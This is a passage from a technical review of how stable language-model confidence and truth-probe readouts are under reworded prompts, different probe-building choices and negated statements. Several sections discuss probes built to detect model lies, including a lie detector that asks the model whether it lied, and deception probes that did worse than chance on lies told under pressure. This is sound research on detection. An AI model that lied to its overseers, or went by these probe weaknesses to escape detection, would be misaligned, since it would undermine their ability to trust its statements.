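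The high robustness of P(IK) and verbal confidence is not much of an advantage, because neither responds much to the answer. P(True) is a more informative comparison with the probe. On SciQ, P(True) was about as sensitive as the probe, but its score moved less than half as much between instructions. On PopQA, the two were almost equally robust, and P(True) was two and a half times as sensitive. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, P(True) was more robust and more sensitive than the probe.

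A compressed scale does not explain the advantage of P(True). Compression would reduce the standard deviation and sensitivity by about the same factor, so the ratio of the first to the second would stay roughly the same. On SciQ that ratio is about 3.6 for P(True) (0.18 divided by 0.05) and 1.9 for the probe. On PopQA the ratios are 3.6 and 1.3. These ratios are rough because the published figures have only two decimal places, but the gap is too large to come from rounding.

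The probe was still often better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.75 on SciQ, against 0.73 for P(True), and 0.88 on PopQA, against 0.80. P(True) did better on TriviaQA, with 0.70 to the probe's 0.67. Across all the models and readouts that Xia and colleagues tested, higher robustness tended to go with lower AUROC and lower sensitivity (rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.47). Choosing a readout for robustness alone would therefore tend to select one that is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

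A score read from inside the model can be steady. Two other internal readouts each reduce the spread of the model's hidden activations or attention weights to a single number, which a small regression converts to a probability. Both had a robustness of at least 0.98 on every dataset, but their sensitivity never exceeded 0.05, and their AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.61.

Stability also varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. For the Mistral model's answer about the element Ti, the probe's score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across the ten instructions, while P(True) ranged from 0.01 to 0.84. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named the electrode where oxidation occurs, the probe's score stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but P(True) was 1.00 under five instructions and 0.00 under the other five.

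Xia and colleagues suspect that SAPLMA is unstable because it reads the last token of the answer. Llama 70B answered "Concave lens" in one sample and "Concave" in another when asked which lens is thicker at its edges, and the probe scored these 0.07 and 1.00. This example comes from their test of repeated answers, but the robustness test also allows answers that differ in wording but not in meaning. Some of the movement listed in the table as an effect of the instruction may therefore come from the model wording its answer differently.

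Part of the probe's disadvantage also comes from where researchers took the measurement, which made the test easier for P(True) and verbal confidence. The probe's activations come from a text that includes the answering instruction. P(True) uses a new prompt, and if that prompt leaves out the original instruction, rewording the instruction can change P(True) only by changing the answer. The same applies to a separate text classifier in the benchmark, which receives only the question and answer and had a robustness of 0.98 or 0.99.

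### Changing the confidence request

Verbal confidence reaches a robustness of 0.99 only when the wording of the confidence request stays the same. When Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of that request, robustness averaged 0.913, with a low of 0.895 on PopQA. Larger models gave more consistent ratings, while models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble when choosing a phrase from a lettered list.

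Even these lower figures are higher than SAPLMA's robustness to reworded instructions on three of the four datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, verbal confidence had a robustness of 0.92 to a new confidence request, while SAPLMA had 0.86 to a new answering instruction. The two changes are too different to compare directly, but these results do not support the view that probes are more stable than verbal confidence.

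The most negative result for verbal confidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who committed to their hypotheses and pass marks before running the study. They predicted that different ways of asking for confidence would rank a model's answers similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60. They asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 500 questions from each of six sets of trivia and mathematics problems. Each model gave its confidence in three formats:

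- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The numbers had a correlation of 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choice to answer. The labels had a correlation of 0.25 with the choice to answer.

Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right earns an average of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points by answering and zero by passing, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.7 points on average. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

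These correlations probably exaggerate how much confidence changes with wording. The numerical ratings were bunched at the top of the scale, so they barely distinguished between questions and could not correlate strongly with the other formats. The formats also differ in more than wording. Choosing whether to pass requires a model to apply a scoring rule, which a model with 0.5 billion parameters may do badly regardless of its confidence. The three formats are therefore not interchangeable in small Qwen models, but the results don't establish that slightly rephrasing one format would be as disruptive. The seven requests used by Xia and colleagues had a much smaller effect on larger models.

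Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a probe and with agreement among ten sampled answers. The probe correlated moderately with agreement in most combinations of model and task, while stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the probe. Calibrating each combination separately raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe to 0.83, but mostly because both then reflected which tasks were hard. The probe was about 1.6 times as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, though not as good as agreement.

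This comparison does not show that the probe is steadier, because the probe was never tested on reworded questions. The probe also predicted disagreement among the sampled answers rather than correctness. On most of the trivia tasks, a simple classifier based on the words in the question predicted this disagreement about as well as the probe did at the first layer where it became informative.

Rewording the task prompt can also stop a model from stating its confidence as a readable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, with five versions of the task prompt and 500 examples for each. They kept the confidence request the same and counted how many replies contained a readable number. For Mistral 7B on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, the share was 0.2% with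 one task prompt and 98.8% with another. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lower figure to 32.4%. A stability score that drops unreadable replies would not reflect this failure. A probe and P(True) always return a number, which is a practical advantage even when the number is unstable.

Rewording a prompt can change the size of a bias more than its direction. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that each of their five main models stated an average confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above its accuracy. All five were still overconfident when the request asked for a percentage, and in four of them the gap changed by less than 10 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 60 points to 32, although only one prompt version produced enough readable replies for the 32-point estimate.

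Some of their prompt changes also affected the answers. Moving the task instruction away from the sentence to be classified lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points on SST-2 and on AG News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic. Kim and Kang observe that studies that change the prompt usually change the scored answer too, so those studies' results mix unstable confidence with unstable answers.

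P(True) also comes from asking the model a question, and the wording can matter. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) kept each model's multiple-choice answer fixed and had the model judge it under two prompts. One asked whether the answer was correct, and the other described the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the AUROC of P(True) differed by at most 0.026 between the prompts in all five models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the AUROC for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.620 with the audit prompt and 0.548 with the other. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.665 and 0.667. Phalod did not report how much individual scores changed.

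Some probes also depend on such a question. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a lie detector that asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply. The median balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to lies and honest answers, was 0.82 with the original question and 0.79 with each of two alternatives that asked about honesty or truthfulness. The differences were small and inconsistent across models. But a new probe was trained for each wording, so these results don't show how well a probe trained on one wording works on another.

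### Frozen probes on reworded text

Two studies of frozen probes on TruthfulQA show how much the type of paraphrase matters. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on the original answers of Qwen2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, compared with 0.998 on its training data. Differences between paraphrases of the same answer accounted for about 5% of the variance in the part of the activation space that separated right from wrong answers.

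The paraphrases in that study were mild: each added an opening such as "Simply put" or "The answer is" and left the answer unchanged. The final tokens therefore stayed the same, and Xia and colleagues suspect that those tokens cause much of SAPLMA's instability. The probe was also tested on new questions, so the drop from 0.998 to 0.926 may not be due to the new wording alone.

Rewording the questions had a far larger effect in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which looked for a direction indicating honesty in the activations of models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. On the original questions, the direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in all five models. On 106 held-out questions, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 after word substitutions, changes in sentence structure, or translation into another language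 and back. In Llama 3.1 8B, substituting words lowered the AUROC as much as changing the sentence structure did (both to 0.59), and translation lowered it to 0.58.

That collapse may be specific to models with this unusual training, and a direction for honesty is not the same as one for truth. But it shows that almost perfect separation on one set of wordings does not guarantee good separation on others. Mahaut and colleagues' truth probes, which were trained on a much larger and more varied set of statements, kept most of their accuracy when the statements were paraphrased.

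Adding an instruction, another kind of rewording, can change where a truth direction points. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements plus an instruction to judge whether they are correct. On simple factual tasks, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Probes trained without the instruction were less accurate on some tasks when it was present, but their accuracy did not collapse. Two nearly perpendicular directions can both separate true statements from false ones if the two groups differ along both.

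### Why the results differ

Most of these results can be explained by which text comes before the point where each readout is measured. When a probe is read at the end of the answer, rewording the instruction, the question or the answer can change its score, but rewording the confidence request cannot, because the request comes later.

This also explains why question-only probes look steady in one study and comparatively unsteady in another. Xia and colleagues never reworded the question and found a robustness of at least 0.96 for P(IK). Mahaut and colleagues reworded it, and the accuracy of their question-only probe varied more than that of any other readout. The two studies also used different measures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

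The probe has the advantage of being unaffected by the wording of the confidence request, but that request is the easiest part of the prompt to control. A company that uses verbal confidence can write one request and never change it. It can't make every user phrase a question the same way, and differences in that phrasing can affect the probe too. Fixing the request is less satisfactory for a researcher trying to measure what a model believes, because if two reasonable requests give different numbers, choosing one doesn't explain why its number should be right.

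### Untested models and rewordings

None of these studies tests a frozen probe, sequence likelihood, P(True) and verbal confidence on the same paraphrased claims and reports how much each score moves. Mahaut and colleagues came closest. They ran four readouts on the same paraphrases but published the variation on individual facts only for the probe. Xia and colleagues measured individual variation for all the readouts but never changed the question, explaining that more aggressive rewording risks changing the meaning or making the question ambiguous. For example, one of Mahaut and colleagues' paraphrases of "In what city was Louis Renault born?" asks in what metropolis he made "his appearance", which could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to confidence.

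There is also little evidence on the strongest models. The largest model in any of these probe comparisons is a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters, released in 2024. Researchers who can't access a closed model's activations can test only its outputs. For GPT-4o, Xia and colleagues found a robustness of 0.976 for P(True), 0.962 for verbal confidence and 0.949 for sequence likelihood. Verbal confidence was the steadiest of the three in the open models but not in GPT-4o, so the order in the open models may not hold for others. Their benchmark also included two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which showed an overall pattern similar to that of the other models. But the questions needed only short factual answers in English, so the results don't show how the readouts compare after a long chain of reasoning, in a multi-paragraph answer or in another language.

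## How much does a probe's reading depend on how the probe was built?

The stability figures so far treat each probe as fixed. To build a probe, a researcher chooses training statements and their labels, a layer, a token position, a type of classifier, and a template to put around each statement. The probe's reading can depend on these choices, much as output confidence depends on the choice of prompt. Two probes built in equally defensible ways can give the same claim different probabilities, and testing either one alone on reworded claims will not reveal the difference.

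In the two-dimensional example, the probe with w = (2, 1) and b = −2.5 gives "Paris is in France" a score of 0.88. A second probe might ignore the second activation and use w = (2, 0) and b = −2, which gives the same statement 0.83. Both probes separate the true and false training statements well. The first gives the average true and false statements 0.92 and 0.08, and the second gives them 0.88 and 0.12. But a claim with activations of (0.9, 1.6) gets 0.71 from the first probe and 0.45 from the second.

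Machine-learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it also occurs outside language models. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) describes image, news-text and sound classifiers that perform equally well on a test set but make very different predictions for some items.

### Layer, classifier and template

Reasonable criteria can select different layers of the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 12, where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer where a linear boundary best separates true statements from all others, which is layer 17 or 18, depending on the topic. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the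 ratio of between-group to within-group variance also peaks at different layers for different tasks.

Accuracy may not be enough to choose a classifier. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, called regularization. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) varied this penalty from strong to none, and the probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. The direction of w still changed with the penalty, so the paper leaves logistic regression out of its main analysis.

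The penalty also affects the probabilities directly. If a boundary separates the training statements perfectly, larger weights always fit the labels better, and only the penalty keeps them from growing without limit. Doubling w and b in the first two-dimensional probe raises the probability for "Paris is in France" from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing any classifications. Platt scaling can correct this difference in scale, but it cannot make two probes with different directions agree.

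*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four types of classifier. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible gap, were the most accurate. A mean-difference probe did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse. SAPLMA is also a small neural network, so its low robustness in Xia and colleagues' tests may not carry over to linear probes.

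Even a simple rule for choosing which token to probe may not select equivalent tokens in different models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that Llama's chat format puts more tokens before a reply than Gemma's does, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each.

Adding an instruction to judge a statement can turn the truth direction a probe finds by almost 90 degrees, but *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that rewording the instruction made little difference. Probes trained with "Is the following correct?" pointed in nearly the same direction as probes trained with a request to answer "TRUE or FALSE".

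The largest study of these choices concerns deception rather than truth. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 linear probes to detect whether a model's instructions told it to be honest or deceptive. Each training example paired a factual statement with one of two system prompts, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or its deceptive counterpart. They then calculated how much of the variation in the probes' AUROC came from each choice, and repeated the analysis on a larger model:

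| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The prompts used to build a probe can greatly affect how well it detects lies. On a set of lies told under pressure, a probe built from the standard pair of prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A pair written specifically about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697.

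These percentages probably overstate how much the template matters for a truth probe. In this design the two prompts define the labels, so changing them changes what the probe learns to detect. The layer's share is small partly because Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes, the variation is between separately trained probes, so it does not show how much a frozen probe's scores would change.

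### Changing the labels

Dies and colleagues changed a probe's labels and compared the effect with that of changing a prompt. They ran their test, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), on sixteen open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, the data include statements that are neither. Some describe invented things that cannot have been in a model's training data ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). Others come from fiction the model has probably seen ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean").

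Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and applied it to the same true test statements. They counted a retraction whenever the original probe classified a statement as true and the retrained one did not. Their main probe, sAwMIL, is a linear classifier that uses the activations at all of a statement's tokens and can treat "neither" as a separate category.

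For the output-based version, they asked each model whether a statement was true, false or neither, and took the most probable of three answer letters. They then repeated the question with 100 invented statements in front of it. The table gives the retractions as the paper reports them, as a share of all true test statements, and recalculated from its counts as a share of the statements accepted as true at baseline:

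| Subject | Probe, reported | Probe, recalculated | Prompting, reported | Prompting, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 2% | 36.3% | 59% |
| Medicine | 4.5% | 6% | 27.1% | 66% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 47% | 21.4% | 53% |

The recalculation matters because only statements that were accepted at first can later be retracted. When prompted, the models initially accepted 61% of the true statements about cities, 41% of those about medicine and 40% of the word definitions. The probes accepted 94%, 77% and 70%, respectively. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that retractions under prompting depend on how many statements were initially accepted, but their percentages do not adjust for this.

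For word definitions, the probe looks less stable than prompting in the reported figures and slightly more stable in the recalculated ones. Neither result is strong evidence, because when changes in both directions are counted, the two methods were about equally unstable. The verdict changed for 41% of all true definitions with the probe and 38% with prompting. For cities and medicine, the probe's verdicts changed far less than prompting's on any of these measures. One model is probably missing from the probe's medical results, which contain 10,215 verdicts (15 × 681), compared with 10,896 (16 × 681) for prompting.

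Even the recalculated figures do not show that activations are steadier than outputs, because the two tests change different things. Relabeling moves only the probe's boundary and leaves the activations for each test statement unchanged. Adding 100 statements to the prompt changes the model's input, and therefore its activations. To compare the readouts under the same change, researchers would need to apply the original probe, without retraining it, to test statements that follow the same 100 invented ones.

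The size of the disturbance also differs, because the prompt always contains 100 invented statements, while relabeling affects every invented statement in the probe's training data. The word-definition dataset has 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so after relabeling, most of the examples labeled "true" are invented. The city dataset has 1,752 invented statements and 2,768 true ones. This imbalance may explain part of the probe's instability on word definitions, but not the whole pattern, since the medical data had the smallest share of invented statements but more retractions than the city data.

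Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilizes truth judgments, because relabeling fictional statements caused far fewer retractions than relabeling invented ones. But every dataset contains fewer fictional statements than invented ones, so relabeling them is a smaller change. Their control also casts doubt on the conclusion. When they labeled meaningless random vectors as true, the probe retracted 183 city statements, almost as many as the 213 it retracted for invented statements.

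The prompting results are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because the number of added statements is always 100. Fictional statements still caused retraction rates of 43%, 60% and 45% on the recalculated basis, compared with 59%, 66% and 53% for invented statements. No control adds 100 ordinary statements, so it is unclear how much of either effect comes from the amount of text before the question.

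### One relabeling, two probes

Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mean-difference probe, and the result reversed. The table shows retractions as a share of the statements each probe accepted at baseline, again recalculated from the counts:

| Subject | sAwMIL, invented | sAwMIL, fictional | Mean difference, invented | Mean difference, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 24% |
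| Medicine | 6% | 0.8% | 3% | 52% |
| Word definitions | 47% | 6% | 3% | 19% |

With the mean-difference probe, fictional statements reduced stability the most in every subject, and word definitions were no longer the least stable subject. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe rather than to the models. Fictional statements produce activations far from those of factual ones, so moving them into the "true" group can shift that group's average substantially.

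In the two-dimensional example, true statements average (2, 1) and false ones average (0, 0). Suppose a researcher adds as many fictional statements as true ones, averaging (−2, 5), and labels them true. The average of the "true" group moves to (0, 3). The new probe has w = (0, 3) and b = −4.5, and its reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.14, down from 0.88, even though the statement's activations have not changed.

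That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the main result. Relabeling the same invented definitions produced a 47% retraction rate with one probe and 3% with the other. If the mean-difference results mostly reflect the probe, the sAwMIL results may too, and the experiment has no independent way to tell which probe better represents the model's own stability. The mean-difference probe accepted more true statements at baseline, but this doesn't prove it is better, because a probe can accept more true statements simply by labeling more statements true, including false ones.

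### Probes trained without labels

CCS doesn't require a choice of labels because it trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. But features other than truth can also reverse between the two versions. Suppose a prompt describes a character, Alice, who always gives the wrong answer about companies. For a question about a company whose correct answer is "Yes", a probe that tracks truth might give "Yes" 0.95 and "No" 0.05, while a probe that tracks Alice's answers gives 0.05 and 0.95. Both probes have a loss of 0.0025, even though their readouts are opposite.

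Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, trained CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They asked the model to identify the topic of a text after a few worked examples in which a character named Alice answered correctly except about companies. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the real topic, though the probes differed only in their random starting weights. With ordinary worked examples, CCS was accurate on both companies and other topics, so the starting weights mattered most when the prompt contained a competing feature.

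EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reported that CCS performance can vary widely between runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe may take many attempts. Farquhar and colleagues also cite earlier work that built several different probes, all with low CCS loss and high accuracy, so a low loss does not identify the right probe.

Prompt format can affect a probe's accuracy even when the prompt contains no competing opinion. Farquhar and colleagues tried three natural prompt templates on TruthfulQA. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain template and improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, with or without a professor as the speaker. The gain was largest for two simpler unsupervised methods, and other models showed less systematic differences. Without labels, a researcher has no principled way to choose among the templates.

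Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as a stereotype about women and a positive statement about women as leaders, in sixteen models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is high when a probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both:

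contradiction index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

If the probe gives the safe statement 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", and the harmful one 0.2 and 0.8, the index is (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26. In the larger models, the index differed by an average of 0.073 between a dataset built only by adding "not" and one that also included freely worded opposites. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.322.

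This is evidence that the probes respond to negation, but we can learn little from it about how stable a single score is. The datasets contain different statements, and Sadiekh and colleagues trained a new probe for each dataset. They also averaged ten training runs, which removes most of the variation from random starts that Farquhar and colleagues observed. The comparison leaves out layers where accuracy was below 62.5%, almost half of the layers in the larger models.

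### Reducing the variation, or reporting it

Averaging several probes is the simplest remedy, but it works only to the extent that the probes make different errors. If each of K probes has errors with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Averaging ten probes with s = 0.12 reduces the standard deviation to 0.04 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.09 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Probes trained on the same statements are likely to share many errors. Averaging can also make a readout steadier without making it more informative. For example, if half of a set of CCS probes give a claim 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05, the average is a steady 0.5.

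In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) combined 128 or 256 unsupervised probes at a time. On a set of political claims, the prompt asked for factual correctness, but most methods sorted the claims by political leaning. Only some of the combined probes followed correctness more closely. They also tried training CCS partly on labeled examples from an easier task. Neither approach was reliable across their tests, and they measured accuracy rather than how much the probes disagreed about individual claims.

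Probes can also be trained for stability. EleutherAI penalized variation in a probe's score across paraphrases of the same claim, which favors directions at right angles to the changes that rewording causes. They tested the probes on models trained to make systematic errors in some contexts. Averaged over all layers, their best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a mean-difference probe, and they judged that the paraphrase penalty "might be slightly useful". Combining scores across paraphrases and across the "Yes" and "No" versions had a large effect, but they did not measure the two separately. They reported AUROC and not the variation itself, so the penalty could have made scores steadier without this appearing in their results.

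The evidence for mixing training data and templates is also indirect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* cites earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets helped probes work on new tasks, but this doesn't show that scores for reworded claims became steadier. Choosing a single template carefully has helped a little. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average AUROC across ten deception datasets from 0.689 to 0.721 by using labeled validation examples to select the best pair of prompts. Picking the best pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that required the test labels.

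Researchers can also report the variation instead of trying to remove it. They would train probes with different reasonable choices of layer, template, classifier and random start, keep those with accuracy close to the best, and give the range of scores for each claim. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a measure called ambiguity, the share of test items on which at least two such models disagree. If twenty probes are each 95% accurate but give conflicting answers on 150 of 1,000 claims, the ambiguity is 15%.

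Probes with similar directions can still disagree about claims near the boundary, so comparing directions is not a substitute for comparing the probes' answers. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) compared CCS probes by the angle between their directions and suggested that later work also measure how often the probes agree on test items. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) use labeled validation data to find and correct local biases where good models disagree. They developed this method for general prediction tasks, and applying it to a truth probe would require reliable labels for claims similar to the disputed ones.

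## Do truth probes carry over to new kinds of statement?

A truth probe trained on simple facts usually works on simple facts about other topics. Its performance on negated statements depends on the model and the layer, and some probes rank nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes also do much worse on statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic.

Transfer matters because researchers can train a probe only on claims whose truth they already know, while a readout of belief would be most useful for claims they can't check. A credence also has to cover many kinds of proposition. If a model's credence in "Paris is in France" is 0.9, its credence in "Paris is not in France" should be 0.1. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) note in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that formal theories of belief cover a set of propositions that includes the negation of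 each one, so negation is a natural first test.

A probe can also do worse than guessing on a new kind of statement. If its AUROC is near 0, its scores separate true from false statements almost perfectly, but they rank the false ones as more likely to be true. Reversing the scores would fix this, but only someone who already knew the ranking was backwards would know to do it.

### New topics

When Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on a topic it had not seen, the new statements had much the same form as the training statements. Marks and Tegmark changed the form as well. Each of their main datasets repeats one template, with statements like "The city of Paris is in France", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number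 comparisons with any of the three training methods were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

Transfer improved with model size. In LLaMA-2-7B, the activations for number comparisons clustered by features such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A feature such as "the first number is larger" would produce this pattern, because it correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both datasets.

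Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model might learn a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that tells them apart can predict later words better. The researchers trained a one-layer model on data with this property. It quickly memorized individual facts, and over a longer period learned to separate true from false statements with a linear boundary, which improved its predictions. This explains how one truth direction could arise, but Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that it leaves open whether the same direction would work for many kinds of fact.

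*How well do truth probes generalise* covers a wider range of material, with 18 datasets that include news topics and the sentiment of reviews. It tests about 1,500 probes in Llama-2-13b-chat and compares each probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset with the best accuracy any probe reached there. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of that best accuracy, and the top probe recovered 93%. Weak probes can score well on this measure, because if the best accuracy on a set of two-way questions is 60%, guessing recovers 83% of it. For most datasets, the test checked only whether a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question, so it doesn't show that a score of 0.8 means the same thing on new material.

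### Changing the model's answers

A probe can classify statements accurately from information that doesn't affect the model's own answers. To find activations that do affect them, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced the activations at one position and layer with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including the final period, pushed the model's answer toward "TRUE".

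Next, they added a probe's direction to those activations while the model judged false statements about Spanish words. They scaled the direction so that it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Then

effect = (D for false statements after the change − D for false statements before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements before).

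An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model accepted the false statements as confidently as true ones. If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises the second figure to 0.45, the effect is 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. The table shows results for directions from two kinds of training text:

| Training text | Method | Effect in 13B | Effect in 70B |
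|---|---|---|---|
| City locations and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| City locations and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The top row is strong evidence that the models use something along the mean-difference direction, and that it isn't specific to cities. The third row makes it harder to identify what they use. Marks and Tegmark derived that row's direction from text that makes no factual claims, by comparing passages ending in the most probable token with passages ending in the 100th most probable. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, yet the direction changed the models' answers almost as much as the one from city statements.

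Marks and Tegmark suggest an explanation. For the Spanish statements, truth and log-probability correlated at 0.95 in the 70B model, so making a statement seem more probable could have much the same effect as making it seem true. Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where the correlation is negative, would help tell the two effects apart.

### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe on LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They trained it on affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. In a second test, they added several hundred negated statements on a different topic to the training data, along with the affirmative version of every test statement. For each test they used the most accurate of ten probes:

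| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, with negations about companies in training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, with negated facts in training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Probes trained without negations do worse than guessing in five of the six results on negated statements. At layer 56, the probe classified 82% of the original statements correctly. Because negating a statement reverses its truth value, accuracy on the negated versions would be 82% if adding "doesn't" reversed every classification and 18% if it reversed none. The observed 37% suggests that it reversed only about 30% of them, if right and wrong classifications were equally likely to flip.

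The second test is stronger evidence against the probes, because they had been trained on both negation and the facts in question. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in statements that differ even slightly. Later researchers confirmed that such failures occur but explained them differently.

### Two directions instead of one

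In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argue that true and false statements separate along two directions. Along the general direction, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, negation swaps the sides, so true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, because both separate true from false in its training data.

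Suppose the first of two activations carries the general signal and the second carries the polarity-sensitive one:

| Statement | True? | Activations | Trained on affirmative statements | Trained on both forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (0.5, 1) | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Paris is in Poland | No | (−0.5, −1) | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Paris is not in Poland | Yes | (0.5, −1) | 0.18 | 0.62 |
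| Paris is not in France | No | (−0.5, 1) | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Subtracting the false activations from the true ones for the affirmative statements gives w = (1, 2). With these weights, the true statement "Paris is not in Poland" has a weighted sum of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and a score of 0.18. If the training data includes both affirmative and negated statements, the second activation averages zero for true and false statements alike, so w = (1, 0). That probe ranks all four statements correctly, but its scores are closer to 0.5 because it doesn't use the second activation, which is the stronger signal.

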